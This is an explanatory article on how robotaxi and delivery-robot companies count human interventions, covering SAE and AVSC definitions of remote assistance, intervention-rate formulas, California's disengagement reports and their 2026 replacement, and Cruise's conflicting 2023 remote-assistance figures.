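# Human intervention rates in deployed robots: what company figures measure and why they do not compare

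## What counts as an intervention, and what it is divided by

An intervention is any act by a person that helps, corrects, stops or rescues a robot while it is working. For example, someone in an office answers a question from a robotaxi that has stopped at a blocked lane, or a worker walks out to set upright a delivery robot that has tipped over on a kerb. Companies that run robotaxis, delivery robots, warehouse robots and humanoids publish figures on how rarely people intervene, and readers usually take these figures as a measure of how autonomous the robots are.

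An intervention rate is the number of interventions of a stated kind, or the time they took, divided by a stated exposure. Exposure is the amount of work during which the interventions happened, measured in kilometres, hours, trips, deliveries or items. The industry has no standard definition of either the interventions or the exposure. In the worked example below, the choice of definitions makes two honest counts of the same robots on the same day differ by a factor of a hundred.

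### One request, from start to end

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the way its robotaxis get help to phoning a friend. When a car meets a particular situation on the road, it contacts a person for more information, and often no further help is needed. techyes' *Waymo driverless stuck traffic roadside assistance video* recounts a 2021 ride that needed more. The car needed to turn right into a street where orange cones blocked the lane. It requested help from a remote specialist, who gave incorrect guidance. The car then had trouble getting back to its route, and Waymo's roadside team had to complete the trip. Depending on the counting rule, that ride counts as one request, one answer, one recovery, one failed trip, or all of these.

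Laid out in order, the stages at which a count could start or stop are these:

1. The software meets a scene that it cannot interpret, or a manoeuvre that it has no permission to make. It may slow down or stop. Nobody outside the robot knows yet.
2. It sends a request for help, a signal that asks a person for input.
3. It waits. The lorry in front may drive off in the meantime, in which case the software carries on by itself and withdraws the request.
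4. A person looks at the camera images and responds before the robot has resolved the matter. This makes it an answered request.
5. The software uses the answer or rejects it.
6. The robot resumes its task, or fails to, and somebody has to go and fetch it.

A company that counts at stage 2 includes every request that ended without an answer. Counting at stage 4 leaves those out, although a person may already have been reading the screen when the request ended. At stage 5, the software may reject an answer, in which case a person did the work but the robot did not use it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the driving system "can decide to use or reject" advice from remote staff, so this case is possible, at least as the company describes its system. A count that begins at stage 6 includes only the failures that remote help did not resolve.

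The duration of an intervention also depends on how a company defines it. Timing can start when the robot stops, when it sends the request, or when a person opens the request, and it can end when the person sends an answer or when the robot moves again. If a car sends three requests at one building site, a company may log three events or one.

Some interventions happen without a request from the robot, as when a safety monitor riding in the vehicle grabs the wheel or a warehouse worker hits the stop button. A robot can also be wrong without showing any sign of doubt, in which case stages 2 to 5 never happen and a log of requests has no entry for the error.

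### Kinds of help, and who defines them

The most careful definitions come from road vehicles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), or J3016, is the engineering standard behind the "levels" of driving automation. Its central term, the dynamic driving task, covers everything a driver does in real time: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, recognising and classifying what is on it, responding, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination. At Level 4, the level relevant to robotaxis, the automated system performs the entire task within its operating conditions (the places, weather, hours and speeds for which its makers designed it). If it cannot continue, it can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. The standard defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that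 lowers the risk of a crash.

J3016 defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person at a distance gives to a driverless vehicle so that the trip can continue. Help counts only if it is "event-driven" and the event is a situation that the automated system cannot manage. According to the notes, the system keeps performing the complete driving task while it receives help. SAE International gives two examples. In one, a car cannot get round unannounced roadworks, and a person supplies a new path. In the other, a car stops before an object that seems too large to drive over; the person sees from the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

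In remote driving, a person who is not in the driver's seat performs part or all of the driving task in real time, including braking, steering and accelerating. The remote driver "has the authority to overrule" the automated system. SAE International avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently. It also uses "request to intervene" only for a Level 3 system's alert that a person standing by should take over promptly. A Level 4 robotaxi's call to a remote assistant does not count, because the car can stop safely even if nobody replies.

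The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group that publishes through SAE, wrote a best practice to clear up confusion between remote assistance and remote driving. AVSC (2023) defines remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations from a remote location "without direct control of the vehicle". The conditions that lead a vehicle to ask for help are called "triggers", and they arise when circumstances exceed what the system was designed to handle. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes a three-step process in which the vehicle collects data, a trigger occurs and the assistant responds. The best practice separates remote assistance from dispatching, remote monitoring and customer support, even where one employee does several of these jobs. It also treats remote assistance as not safety-critical,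 and the assistant has no duty to notice a danger and step in.

Its worked example is a confirmation, the lightest kind of help. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary markings lead traffic onto the shoulder, where the car may not normally drive. The software has already interpreted the markings but requests confirmation before breaking the usual rule, and the assistant checks the sensor data and confirms. Giving advice takes more work. The examples in Waymo's 2024 description, which The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* quotes, range from marking a lane as closed, to asking the car to use a particular lane, to proposing a path for the software to consider. Confirming and proposing a path each count as one answered request, though proposing a path requires far more thinking from the person.

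Two kinds of help involve people on site. An on-site monitor, in the vehicle or walking beside the robot, can take over without a request. In road testing, the switch from automated to manual driving is called a disengagement, and California has its own legal definition of the term for the reports it requires. On-site recovery means that someone travels to the robot to move, reset or repair it. One kind of help can replace another. J3016 describes a campus delivery vehicle that breaks down, parks itself at the roadside, and gets home under the control of a remote driver. A company that forbids remote driving would have to send someone out, and would then report one more recovery for the same breakdown.

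Other bodies draw the lines elsewhere:

- In the British vocabulary, BSI (2023) excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance, and BSI puts interventions of that sort, when they come from beyond line of sight, under remote driving.
- For low-speed shuttles and delivery vehicles on fixed routes, ISO (2025) uses the single term "remote support" for advice and for temporary remote driving alike.
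- EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), a slide from a European symposium that builds on the AVSC document, sorts by the function involved: assistance touches tactical functions, dispatch strategic ones, and remote driving operational ones such as steering.
- In the UN talks on vehicle rules, a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would clarify that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were never meant to differ, and would note that this aspect of automated driving is still developing.

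"One remote support event per 1,000 km" and "one remote assistance event per 1,000 km" would be different claims, because only remote support includes remote driving.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has long worked on self-driving car safety, told AutoVision News that the AVSC document was useful and timely. He has since challenged the distinction it rests on, between assisting and driving. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) argues that the two are regions of one spectrum, and that for current systems any remote assistance involving vehicle motion should probably be called driving.

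His main case is a crash in San Francisco. A remote assistant told a Waymo car that a traffic light was green when it was red. The car entered the junction, and the mishap involved a crossing vehicle that had the right of way. Nobody suffered serious injury. Ordinarily, Koopman reasons, whoever decides to enter a junction against a red light is the driver and takes the blame. Here the decisive judgment came from the assistant. He generalises: a person whose input can proximately cause a crash is a driver, whatever the company prefers to call the job. In February 2026 Waymo told a US Senate committee that its assistants' information is "just one additional input" to the car. An accelerator pedal is also one input among many to a modern car's computer, Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replied. He suggested there that a robotaxi may in effect drop to Level 2 for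 a few tens of seconds while it gets help, and then return to Level 4. (Level 2 is the level of driver-assistance features that a human supervises.)

The standard, J3016, supports this argument more than the industry's account would suggest, though not completely. J3016 lists recognising and classifying objects among the subtasks of driving, and in its empty-bag example a remote person does that. Its note that the system still performs the complete task reads more like a stipulation than a finding. But J3016 also says explicitly that a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver. The officer only creates conditions that the software takes into account, and by Waymo's description the assistant does much the same. The Level 2 suggestion is the weakest part of the argument, because a Level 2 driver supervises the manoeuvre as it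 happens, and an assistant who answers a question and moves on does not.

It then matters a great deal whether the software can really refuse advice. All seven companies in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible when a proposed path runs into a visible obstacle, but much less so when the advice is about the colour of a traffic light. A car that asks because its cameras cannot identify the colour has little else to check the answer against.

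Under the J3016 definition, a robotaxi that gets an answer every kilometre is still performing the entire driving task, so its operator can truthfully report that the system drove 100% of the distance, even though on Koopman's view some of that distance had a human driver. A company could avoid this dispute by publishing separate counts of confirmations, proposed paths and remote driving.

Koopman has been more consistent about what the number of requests for help implies for safety. He told AutoVision News that frequent requests might be a worry for economies of scale but not for safety. The danger, he said, is a car that should call for help and does not, "driving confused without realizing it". In 2025 he added that tracking how often a robotaxi asks for help is counterproductive for safety if anyone is under pressure to reduce the number. The easiest way to halve the requests is to raise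 the level of doubt at which the software sends one, which does not make the car more competent.

### The figures and their formulas

The simplest figure is a rate, and companies often print it upside down:

events per km = events ÷ km driven

km per event = km driven ÷ events

Hours, trips, deliveries or items can take the place of kilometres. A related figure works at the level of whole tasks:

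share of tasks without help = 1 − (tasks with at least one intervention ÷ all tasks)

The share of tasks completed without intervention can be higher than one minus the number of interventions per task, because a difficult task may need several interventions but counts only once against the share. For a given number of interventions, the share is higher when they are concentrated in fewer tasks.

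The autonomous share is the percentage of time, distance or tasks that the robot completes without a person's input. By time or distance:

autonomous share by time = 1 − (assisted time ÷ total working time)

autonomous share by distance = 1 − (assisted distance ÷ total distance)

The time and distance versions can differ sharply. A car that stands still while it waits for an answer uses time but covers no distance, so a fleet whose robots always stop before asking can report almost 100% by distance, however long they wait. The metres to subtract are clear when a person drives the car remotely, but not when they only give advice. If an assistant draws a path round a parked van, the assisted distance could be counted as the length of that path or as zero.

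Rates and shares of time connect through an identity:

share of time assisted = events per hour × mean duration in hours

Multiplying events per hour by their mean duration gives the fraction of total time spent on assistance. Events per hour is the number of events divided by total hours, and mean duration is total assistance time divided by the number of events, so the number of events cancels. Any two of these three quantities give the third, which helps in checking a company's claims against each other, but only if all three refer to the same events. Combining a rate that includes withdrawn requests with a mean duration measured on answered ones gives a meaningless number.

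The last common figure is about staffing:

operator ratio = robots ÷ remote operators on duty

The number of vehicles per remote agent depends on which vehicles are counted. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. But some of those vehicles are charging, being cleaned or standing idle. Waymo also reported driving over four million miles a week. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles per hour, that is about 267,000 vehicle-hours a week, or about 1,600 vehicles in use at an average moment, which lowers the ratio to about 23. Counting the whole workforce instead of only the agents on shift would lower it further.

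### One invented day

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots completes 1,000 tasks in a day, covering 2,000 km and working for 400 robot-hours. The robots send 500 requests for help. In 350 cases, the robot solves the problem and withdraws the request before anyone answers. People answer the other 150 requests, which come from 120 different tasks and take 20 seconds each. Someone has to go out and recover a robot five times.

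| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per request | 2,000 km ÷ 500 | 4 km |
| Distance per answered request | 2,000 km ÷ 150 | 13.3 km |
| Distance per on-site recovery | 2,000 km ÷ 5 | 400 km |
| Working time per answered request | 400 h ÷ 150 | 2 h 40 min |
| Tasks without an answered request | 1 − 120 ÷ 1,000 | 88% |
| Time unassisted | 1 − (150 × 20 s) ÷ 400 h | 99.8% |

Every row is correct. A critic could write that the company's robots call for help every 4 km. The company could advertise that they run 99.8% autonomously, or that a person has to step in only once every 400 km, if "step in" means going there on foot.

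Using the identity, 0.375 answered requests per robot-hour times 20/3,600 of an hour per request gives 0.0021, which matches the time figure of 0.2%. The percentage is small because each answer is short, and it would stay small even if the robots needed help quite often. With ten times as many answered requests, 1,500 in the day, there would be more answers than tasks, but the robots would still be unassisted 97.9% of the time.

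The 20 seconds also cover only the time spent answering. If each robot had stood still for 40 seconds before each answer arrived, and for 15 seconds on each request it withdrew, the total time lost would be almost four hours, and the share of time without interruption would be 99.0%. That is about five times as much lost time as the 99.8% implies.

These totals don't show what share of tasks had no request at all, a figure a customer might well want. The share could be anywhere from 53%, if each of the 350 withdrawn requests occurred on a separate task with no other request, to 88%, if they all occurred on the 120 tasks that also had an answered request. Finding the actual share requires a log that ties each request to its task.

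### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Researchers on human-robot interaction were working on a similar problem two decades before robotaxis carried paying passengers at scale. They asked how many robots one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, published in 2003, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working above some minimum effectiveness after its user stops paying attention. They set against it the interaction effort, roughly the time that the user needs to get the robot going again. From these two they derive the fraction of a person's time that one robot takes up, the robot attention demand:

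robot attention demand = interaction effort ÷ (interaction effort + neglect time)

Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can effectively operate, is the inverse of attention demand. An ordinary car has a neglect time near zero, so its attention demand and fan-out are both close to 1.

Olsen and Goodrich illustrate this with a simple robot that travels in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Spreading the same density of trees over a larger area does not change its neglect time, but planting them closer together shortens it, even though the robot is the same. Neglect time therefore depends on both the robot and the task, as does kilometres per intervention. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that making the robot slower is an easy way to increase neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot then gets less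 done. Dividing by distance instead of time removes this effect.

A year later Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, replaced neglect time with activity time, the time that a robot makes effective progress after a command until it stops or gets a new one:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

They made the change because their earlier measure consistently overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone in practice. They had put a simulated robot at a random spot, given it a random goal and timed how long it ran. Video recordings showed that users redirected the robot early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it shorter goals because they did not trust it with small problems. Users also spent some of the robot's running time watching it. A test without a user misses this behavior, which is a reason to distrust autonomy figures from trials in which nobody had cause to step in.

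Olsen and Wood split interaction time into four parts: monitoring the robots and choosing which needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out the problem, and expressing the command. In their experience, the last is a minor part when there are several robots. The first two take longer as robots are added, so the simple formula overestimates how many robots one person can manage. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) later used neglect tolerance to study how an operator can use free time to manage several robots.

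Robots in the invented day work 9,600 seconds per answered request, and each answer takes 20 seconds, so by the formula one person should be able to look after 480 robots. If operators also spent 10 seconds looking at each of the 350 requests that the robots then withdrew, the number would fall to about 220. Neither number is a sensible staffing plan, because both assume that requests arrive one at a time. If ten robots reach the same closed street together and one operator spends 20 seconds on each, the tenth robot waits three minutes for help.

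## California's disengagement reports

In 2014 California began requiring companies that test self-driving vehicles on its public roads to report their disengagements, or switches from automated to manual driving. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports every year, and Claims Journal (2020) called them the US public's only standardised measure of the technology. In April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that drop the disengagement count.

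### What the rule counted

Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode either when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". For a vehicle with no driver, a deactivation counted when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

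Many deactivations meet neither condition, so they do not legally count as disengagements. For example, a driver may switch to manual at the end of a shift, or take over out of caution when safety did not actually require it.

Companies had to report if they held either of the state's two testing permits, one for cars with a safety driver and one for cars without. Each company filed a yearly report covering 1 December to 30 November. The report described the cause of each disengagement in plain language and gave the type of road, whether a driver was on board, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. It also gave how many miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode on public roads each month.

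The reports excluded testing on private roads, in other states, in simulation, and with systems below SAE Level 3, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). It also confirms that companies did not have to report disengagements for vehicles running under a deployment permit, which allows operation outside a testing programme, so driverless commercial trips did not count. California Legislature's *AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–2024 session, criticised the DMV for no longer collecting data once a company moved from testing to deployment. Waymo reported about 3.3 million test miles for the year to November 2025. By February 2026 it was driving more than that every week, in California and elsewhere.

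Requests to remote staff also did not count as disengagements, although the list of who could initiate a disengagement included a "remote operator". California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) describes a remote operator as someone who can drive the vehicle from a distance or cause it to reach a minimal risk condition, and advice about a blocked lane does neither. An earlier definition of autonomous mode, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for driverless testing, also covered technology that was "remote and/or on-board", with or without a person actively supervising it. A car could therefore have sent any number of requests in a day without a disengagement, although a remote operator switching the system off because safety required it would have counted as one.

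### One definition, several readings

The definition depends on whether safety "requires" a takeover, and the company makes that judgement. The Robot Report noted in its account of the 2023 filings that each company decides what counts as a disengagement. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams report different things.

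A hypothetical example shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose a company's test cars cover a million miles and their drivers switch to manual 2,000 times. In 1,200 cases the reason is routine, such as the end of a shift. In 60 cases the system detects a fault. In the other 740 the driver dislikes what the car is doing, and when engineers replay those cases in simulation, 40 end in a collision. If the company reports every deactivation, it publishes 500 miles per disengagement. If it leaves out only the routine cases, it publishes 1,250. If it also leaves out the 700 takeovers that looked harmless in simulation, it publishes 10,000, twenty times the first figure for the same driving.

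The 2026 rules require companies to report certain failures "irrespective of the results of simulations that predict the likely outcomes". The clause suggests that such filtering was a concern, since it would have little purpose unless companies had been using simulations to decide what to report, or were likely to.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules says the old rule, section 227.50, required companies to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". But a company that followed the section's wording would have left out many of those interventions.

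The latest published figures cover the year to 30 November 2025. Permit holders drove more than nine million test miles, about twice the 4,498,066 SCVNews reported for the previous year. The company figures below come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a summary of the DMV data by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

| Company and reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
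|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

On these numbers, Zoox's test cars went three times as far between disengagements as Waymo's and 94 times as far as Nuro's. Chance probably does not explain the gap between Zoox and Waymo. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but if they occur at random, its plausible range is still about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, well above Waymo's figure. The remaining explanations are better driving, easier streets and a narrower reading of "requires", and the totals are not enough to distinguish between them.

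Nuro's drop of two thirds in one year is just as hard to interpret. It may reflect a sharp decline in performance, as Consumer Watchdog concluded, but Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and Lucid for San Francisco, and a change of vehicle, streets or instructions to drivers could have affected the rate. The group misinterpreted an average in its headline, which claimed that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention. Some stretches could have been several thousand miles long even though the mean was 646 miles.

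### The league table

Journalists and companies ranked the filings anyway. For 2018, Automotive Fleet reported that Waymo had the lowest disengagement rate, 0.09 per 1,000 miles, and Apple the highest. Waymo publicised its improvement that year, from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement, in a blog post that Robohub cites. Robohub's writer called the statistic messy but still concluded that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers "suggesting real capability".

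*Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) ranked Waymo first among 29 companies for 2020, with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement, and Cruise second, with 28,520.34. The data were less precise than the decimals suggest. Waymo's figure was based on 21 disengagements, so if its staff had classed two more takeovers as necessary for safety, Cruise would have ranked first.

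By the same measure, Waymo did about a third worse in 2025 than in 2020, though few people would conclude that its software had deteriorated. By then the company had moved much of its driving to commercial service, which the reports don't cover, and its test cars may have been left with the harder driving.

Readers also could not correct for easy routes. Companies had to state the road type for each disengagement, but they had to report only total miles per vehicle per month. A reader could therefore count freeway disengagements but could not calculate a rate per freeway mile. A company that tested on wide, quiet roads would get a better figure even if its cars were no better.

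Counting disengagements also put cautious companies at a disadvantage. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble risks reporting more disengagements than a rival whose drivers wait, and drivers who know that the number will be in the news have a reason to wait. The DMV conceded part of this in 2026, when it said that the new data should reflect actual performance issues and not "conservative safety practices". According to Claims Journal, companies had already been questioning the value of the data for years, including some near the top of the table.

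When the DMV was preparing to allow driverless deployment in 2018, Consumer Watchdog defended the crash and disengagement reports, saying they gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology" (quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International). The DMV says the reports offer insight into each permit holder's operations and "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

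The reports had some value for that purpose. Filing was compulsory, and The Robot Report notes that the DMV moved to suspend the permit of Pegasus Technology Holdings when it failed to submit a report. The descriptions of causes could show whether one company's cars kept failing in a particular setting, such as roadworks. A company's rate could also be worth following from year to year if the company interpreted the definition of a disengagement the same way and tested in similar places, but companies did not have to report whether they had done so.

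### Thirty a day, 21 a year

In a 3 February letter to Waymo, Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned whether the company's figures were accurate. A footnote cites a 2021 Reuters article in which an anonymous former Waymo remote operator reportedly said he had to "disengage" the driving system and intervene around 30 times a day. For 2020, Waymo reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles. The letter calls the explanation for the discrepancy "unclear".

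One person who intervenes 30 times a day over 250 working days would intervene 7,500 times a year, more than 350 times Waymo's total for the state. Both numbers could be right. The operator may have used "disengage" for any time he stepped in, and remote advice would not count in the filing because it does not deactivate the autonomous mode. He may also have been helping cars outside California or working in a different year. If he did switch the system off, Waymo may have judged that safety did not require it most of the time.

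Waymo may also have left out events that it should have reported, or the operator's account may have been exaggerated or untypical. The letter is a second-hand source for the account, which comes from one unnamed person. It does not contain enough information to choose between these explanations, and more than one may apply. A log of the operator's sessions would resolve most of the uncertainty if it included the vehicle, the place, the date and whether the autonomous mode was on.

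### What replaced the reports

The DMV announced the new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In its statement of reasons, the department says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that stakeholders had asked for a narrower measure to avoid burdensome reports of routine deactivations.

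The details are in the California DMV's two *Order to Adopt* documents, one for testing and one for deployment. The table lists the reports that relate to interventions.

| Subject | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after a system failure | Monthly, cars with a safety driver | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Immobilisations | Monthly, driverless cars | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking by the automated system | Monthly | No regular report |
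| Miles in autonomous mode | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Requests to remote assistants | No report | No report |

The testing reports in the table become mandatory 120 days after the rules take effect. If the rules took effect on the day of the announcement, that would be late August 2026. The deployment reports start with the first full calendar quarter.

The rules keep the mileage count and the plain-language account of causes. Their biggest improvement is that they cover driverless commercial service, for which companies now have to report miles and immobilisations. Companies must also pass on their federal crash reports. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law.

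For cars with a safety driver, companies report takeovers that respond to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" instead of disengagements. This means a malfunction, in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies still have some discretion over what counts as a malfunction. For example, the software might work exactly as designed but misjudge a gap in traffic, so that the safety driver has to brake. The old definition counted this as a disengagement because safety required the takeover, but under the new one a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The case might not appear in the braking report either, since that report covers braking by the automated system. To be reported there, the braking must reduce speed by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres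 per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

For driverless cars, the main event reported is an immobilisation, in which the vehicle stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that stops at the kerb and cannot continue does not count, however long it stays there. The report gives the length of the stop, what the company tried before a person drove the car, and how the car left the lane.

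Remote assistance appears in the reports only around such stops. A company must state whether a remote assistant tried to get the car moving, and one permitted answer on how the car left the lane is "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". The definition of such a stop, however, requires someone to retrieve or drive the car, so companies may differ on whether to report a stop that a remote assistant resolved. Requests that an assistant answers before the car gets stuck do not appear in the reports. Companies that apply to run driverless cars must describe what triggers remote assistance and give response times and the average and maximum connection delay, but they do not have to say how often they use it.

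### Senate Bill 1246

Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026, and most of it becomes operative on 1 July 2028. It requires companies to send "local incident technicians", in effect recovery crews, to crashes and to vehicles that block traffic or need in-person help.

According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), companies will have to give the DMV records each quarter on:

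- the response times of local incident technicians
- responses to fleetwide emergencies and system failures
- emergency events, immobilisations, obstructions and crashes
- requests from emergency response officials

The DMV must then publish quarterly summary statistics for each manufacturer. If these count immobilisations separately, an outsider could combine them with the mileage reports to calculate how often each company's commercial cars get stuck per million miles.

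The required quarterly data do not include requests for remote help. The law requires companies to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, so they will need to know that number, but they do not have to report it.

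## Cruise in 2023: five figures for one fleet

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, tested in California and filed disengagement reports there. The reports did not show how often its driverless cars asked remote staff for help. Figures on those requests came out over four days in November 2023, after a crash had taken the cars off the road.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped briefly, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of failing to show it the full video, which Cruise disputed. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere within the month, as reported in Fortune's *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (2023).

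### Four days in November

Tripp Mickle, Cade Metz and Yiwen Lu of The New York Times published *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly.* on 3 November. The blog post *Robotaxi Economics* (2023) quotes the passage that caused the trouble. It said that Cruise had 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco, supported by a "vast operations staff" of 1.5 workers per vehicle. Citing two people familiar with the operations, it said that "the workers intervened" every 2.5 to five miles. The Times explained that staff frequently had to "do something to remotely control a car" when it signalled a problem, and Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* repeats that wording.

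Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder and chief executive, replied that Sunday on Hacker News, a technology forum. He wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average, "in complex urban environments". He said the mileage figure in the Times measured how often a car initiated a remote assistance session. Cruise had its cars do this before they were certain to need help, so the software resolved many sessions "before the human even looks at things". (Waymo has since described its own requests in similar terms.) Many other Cruise sessions were confirmations that took seconds, and some took longer because a person had to guide the car through a tricky situation.

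On Monday CNBC asked Cruise for details. Tiffany Testo, a spokesperson, confirmed that Vogt had made the comments and that they were accurate, and she repeated the 2–4% figure. She said that a session began roughly every four to five miles, not every 2.5, and that Cruise had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. She wrote that the assistants gave the cars "wayfinding intel" and did not control them.

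| Figure | What it counts | Exposure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2.5 to 5 miles | "Interventions" in the Times; sessions begun, according to Vogt | Miles driven | Two unnamed people, through the Times |
| 1.5 per vehicle | Operations workers | Vehicles in the fleet | The Times |
| 2–4% | Time with a session open | Time in driverless mode | Vogt, then the spokesperson |
| Every 4 to 5 miles | Sessions begun | Miles driven by the driverless fleet | The spokesperson |
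| 1 per 15 to 20 | Remote assistants | Driverless vehicles on the road | The spokesperson |

The last three are the company's own claims, since CNBC's confirmation also came from Cruise.

The spokesperson's figure of four to five miles falls within the Times's range of 2.5 to five, so Cruise denied only the lower end, although Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet’s human remote assistance system* described the spokesperson's email as a correction of the Times. The Times's sources may have been describing San Francisco or a bad month, while the spokesperson gave an average for all the driverless cars.

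The more important disagreement is over the word "intervened", which implies that a person did something. By Vogt's account, a session could end without that. He did not say how many sessions a person answered, and "many" is imprecise. The cars drove eight to ten miles per answered request if half of the sessions ended before anyone looked, and about 4.4 to 5.6 miles if a tenth did. In the second case, the Times's wording was nearly right.

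Another Cruise figure makes the first possibility harder to accept. The spokesperson told CNBC that staff answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds. A session that ended before a person looked must therefore have ended within three seconds or been among the slowest 2%. Neither group seems likely to include "many" sessions, although a car that asks for help early might sometimes resolve the problem that quickly. Cruise may also have left withdrawn sessions out of the percentage, or counted a session as answered once it appeared on an assistant's screen.

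### How long a session lasted

Cruise's figures imply an average session length, because the share of time spent in sessions equals the rate of sessions multiplied by their mean duration. Calculating it requires an average speed, which the figures did not include. Cruise (2022) had asked California to let its driverless service run at up to 35 mph, so the average in city traffic, with stops at lights and kerbs, must have been well below that. At an assumed 12 mph, four miles take 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) and five miles take 25 minutes (1,500 seconds).

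shortest mean session = 2% × 1,200 s = 24 s

longest mean session = 4% × 1,500 s = 60 s

The result depends on the assumed speed. At 8 mph the range is 36 to 90 seconds, and at 16 mph it is 18 to 45. The Times's lower figure of 2.5 miles would give 15 to 30 seconds at 12 mph.

A mean of 24 to 60 seconds is compatible with Vogt's statement that sessions were often over in seconds if a minority of sessions ran much longer than the rest. In a hypothetical set of 100 sessions, the software resolves 40 after two seconds each, and another 40 are confirmations that take eight seconds each. Those 80 sessions take 400 seconds in total. The other 20 must average 100 seconds for the overall mean to reach 24 seconds, and 280 seconds for it to reach 60. The median session lasts eight seconds in both cases, but the longest 20 sessions take up 83% of all assisted time in the first case and 93% in the second.

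In this example, a car needs long guidance only once every 20 to 25 miles. The public would have learned more about the cars from that interval than from any of the five published figures, because it separates the hard cases from the confirmations. Other distributions fit Cruise's figures equally well, so the true one cannot be determined from them.

The calculation also assumes that the percentage and the mileage describe the same driving. Vogt limited his 2–4% to complex urban environments, while the spokesperson's four to five miles covered the whole driverless fleet. If sessions were more frequent in those environments, the average session there was shorter than the calculated length.

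Fourteen months earlier, Vogt had given Reuters a lower percentage, saying that Cruise's cars in San Francisco relied on humans less than 1% of the time (Carrier Management, 2022). The higher figure later doesn't necessarily mean that the software got worse. In the meantime, Cruise had applied to run its cars faster and at all hours, and it received approval for round-the-clock service in the summer of 2023 (Fortune, 2023). "Rely on humans" may also have meant something narrower than having a session open.

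### Two counts of staff

The Times's figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle is 22 to 30 times as high as Cruise's figure of one remote assistant per 15 to 20 cars, but the two count different people. For the 200 cars in San Francisco, the first gives 300 workers and the second gives 10 to 13 assistants. Shifts explain some of the gap. Keeping one desk staffed for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so 10 to 13 desks need about 42 to 56 employees. If both figures are right, most of the 300 did work other than remote assistance, which could include charging, cleaning and sometimes collecting cars.

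The Times made the two easy to confuse by mentioning "the workers" who intervened directly after giving the figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle. Fortune (2024) put Cruise's workforce at nearly 4,000 employees plus contractors, which gives a much higher ratio of about ten employees per car.

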